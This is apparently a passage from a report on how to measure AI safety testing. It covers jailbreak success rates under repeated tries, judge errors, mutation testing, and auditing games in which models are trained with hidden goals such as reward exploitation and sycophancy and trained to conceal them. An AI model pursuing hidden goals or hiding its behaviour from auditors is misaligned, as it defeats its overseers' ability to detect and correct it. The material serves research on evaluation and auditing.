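Extra tries may sometimes account for most of a method's apparent success. An earlier study compared 17 attack methods with plain harmful requests, but allowed the attacks about 50 tries per goal and the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, one of the safest models in that study, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of the requests. The best attack method in the earlier study reached 88% on this model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different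 judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new method should at least have to beat repeated plain requests.

The number of tries per message can also change which system looks safer. Suppose one assistant has a 2% chance of giving bad advice on any message, while another always gives bad advice on 2% of messages and never on the rest. If a tester sends each message once, both fail on about 2% of messages. If the tester sends each message 50 times and counts a message as failed when any answer is bad, the first assistant fails on about 64% of messages and the second still fails on 2%. A single try better reflects the risk to a patient who asks once, while repeated tries better reflect the risk from an attacker who can keep going.

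### Equal systems with unequal scores

Even with equal numbers of tries, two equally safe systems can get different scores if the judge makes different mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge's error rates below follow from those figures and the reported success rates.

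| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks the judge detects | 76% | 90% |
| Unsuccessful attacks the judge wrongly counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Replies the judge marks correctly | 80% | 80% |
| **Reported success rate** | **46%** | **60%** |

System B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge has a lower threshold for labelling its replies harmful. This can happen even when testers use the same judge for both systems and its overall accuracy is the same on each. Testers need to measure the judge's detection and false-alarm rates separately for each system before they correct for its errors.

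Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. The same problem can affect comparisons of attack methods. If a method tends to produce confused replies that the judge wrongly counts as harmful, it will look more effective than it is.

Supposedly harmful requests can also be harmless, as with ASTRAL's question about animal cruelty. Another set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests in that set's political activities category and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. Testers would record a 100% success rate against a model that answered all ten, although most of its answers might be harmless.

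Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make a comparison valid:

- **Conceptual coherence.** The two rates have to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.
- **Measurement validity.** The rates have to measure those quantities accurately, which requires suitable test requests and a judge whose errors don't distort the comparison.

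They exempt red teaming that isn't meant to measure anything. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however many tries it took, and may reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for. Developers can fix the weakness without knowing the attack's success rate. They need the two conditions only to claim that the repaired version is safer or that the new attack is better.

Testers being compared should also get the same information. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context the auditor receives. If one auditor has the application's real instructions and another has to invent them, any difference in their results may come from the instructions.

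### Planting faults to test the tester

A tester that finds more failures than another may still miss most failures. Researchers can measure how much a tester misses by planting faults in a system and counting how many the tester finds.

Software engineers use *mutation testing* to check how well their tests detect faults. A program makes a small change to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to" in a check on a message's length. It then runs the existing tests on the changed code, called a *mutant*. A test that fails has detected the planted fault, but if every test passes, the developers may need a better test.

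Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, used this method to compare four fuzzers on seven test programs with 141,278 mutations. The best fuzzer, AFL++, ran the changed code for 30.9% of the mutations and detected 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of the total. No fuzzer can detect every mutation, because some don't affect what the program does. In a manual check, however, most of the undetected mutations did change the program's behaviour, though few would have caused a crash.

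Planted faults can show which part of a tester needs work. A tester needs better inputs if its inputs never reach a fault, and a better oracle if they trigger the fault but the tester doesn't detect it. Görz and colleagues conclude that fuzzing researchers now have more to gain from better oracles than from more code coverage.

Lin and colleagues separate these two problems for customer-service agents. They plant faults in conversation transcripts to test the judge alone, and in the agents themselves to test the whole process. The faults include skipping a required check and stating a wrong value. A separate auditor with access to the agent's source code decides whether the tester's findings are real.

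Lin and colleagues used the same setup to check which parts of their tester helped. The tester first maps the steps in an agent's conversations, then aims tests at individual steps on the map. The tests covered distinct points where the agent should check something before proceeding, with averages ranging from 38.8 to 46.0 across four agents. When the test writer received only a summary of the map, the average fell for every agent, by 2.0 to 7.0. Since the agents stayed the same, the difference is good evidence that aiming at individual steps improved the tester's coverage.

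### Language models with hidden behaviours

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a language model to behave badly in a particular way, then ask testers who don't know the behaviour to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 using a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the goal.

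People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. Anthropic therefore developed automated investigators, which can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single investigator found the hidden goal from the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, though the combined system had many more chances to find the right lead.

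Anthropic built another agent to search widely for bad behaviour through hundreds of conversations. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people still had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, agreeing with them when they are wrong, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour by training models on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to reveal its behaviour when questioned. Applying all four combinations of training methods to each of the 14 behaviours produced the 56 models.

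An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a judge counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper that writes varied openings for replies | 51.6% |
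| Chat and a helper that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The most useful tools had a second model generate many different inputs. The investigator often ignored tools that lacked this feature or used them badly. It didn't try the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the investigations where that tool was available.

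The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. In 41 of 64 attempts, the investigator using Petri's results identified the model that wrongly agreed with users, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it recognised an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts with Petri's results, compared with 60 using chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version of Petri with its standard seeds, which mostly described high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, and different seeds might have changed the result.

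Success also depended on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest of the four groups of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, investigators did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised their success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have greatly overestimated them.

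The scoring may also overstate the investigator's practical ability. The investigator gets full credit for one right guess in ten and no penalty for the nine wrong ones, which a developer would have to check. Testers can estimate this extra work by also running the investigator on an unaltered model and counting the faults it reports.

Researchers can also fit a tester too closely to a fixed set of planted faults, just as developers can fit a repair too closely to old tests. Görz and colleagues raise this concern about collections of known bugs, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used the 2025 game both to develop and to evaluate its investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models with 6 of the behaviours for developing their tools, but they included those models in their published averages. In one of their main examples, a tool that examines a model's internal activity raised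 successful attempts from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. That example used one of the 12 development models, so it is weak evidence that the tool would help with an unfamiliar fault.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A high detection rate for planted faults is reassuring only if natural faults are about as easy to find. For ordinary software, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers at Google had fixed, in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* They generated mutants of the code before and after each fix. They counted a mutant as matching a bug if the old tests missed the mutant and the tests that exposed the bug detected it.

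They found at least one such mutant for 1,043 bugs, or 70%. A developer who had written a test for one of these mutants might also have caught the corresponding real bug. Görz and colleagues got a similar result with a different method, finding that mutations could bring back 71 of 100 recent security vulnerabilities after developers had repaired them.

Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of the other bugs to find out why they had no match. Better or additional types of mutation might have matched 27. The other 23 had no obvious equivalent mutation, for example because the error was in a configuration or in the specification itself. Mutation testing can help check whether developers implemented a rule correctly, but it can't reveal that they chose the wrong rule, as when a triage assistant correctly follows an outdated guideline.

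A match between individual faults also doesn't guarantee that a tester's overall score is meaningful. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites Papadakis and colleagues, who found that, after controlling for the number of tests, the share of mutants a test set detects is only weakly related to its ability to detect real faults. Larger sets tend to detect more mutants and more real faults.

With language models, the planting itself can leave clues. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. They gave the original and altered versions of each model the same unrelated web text and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. When they translated the difference into words, terms such as "culinary" appeared.

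An investigator with this information identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges. An investigator limited to chat did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Broad training, such as that used to turn a model into a chat assistant, left few or no such traces. A tool that examines a model's internals may therefore do much better on planted faults than on natural ones. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour.

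Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models had learned to conceal their behaviour, but a triage assistant that overlooks pregnancy would not be trying to hide the fault. A message from a pregnant patient might expose it at once, while questions about hidden goals would reveal nothing. A hospital would learn more by planting faults based on past incidents, such as an instruction that omits blood thinners or a tool that returns an old medication list.

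Suppose the hospital plants ten such faults in separate copies of its assistant, and its tester finds eight. The tester has also found 12 natural faults in the original. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are about 80% of the total and three remain. If natural faults are only half as easy to find, the 12 are about 40% of the total and 18 remain.
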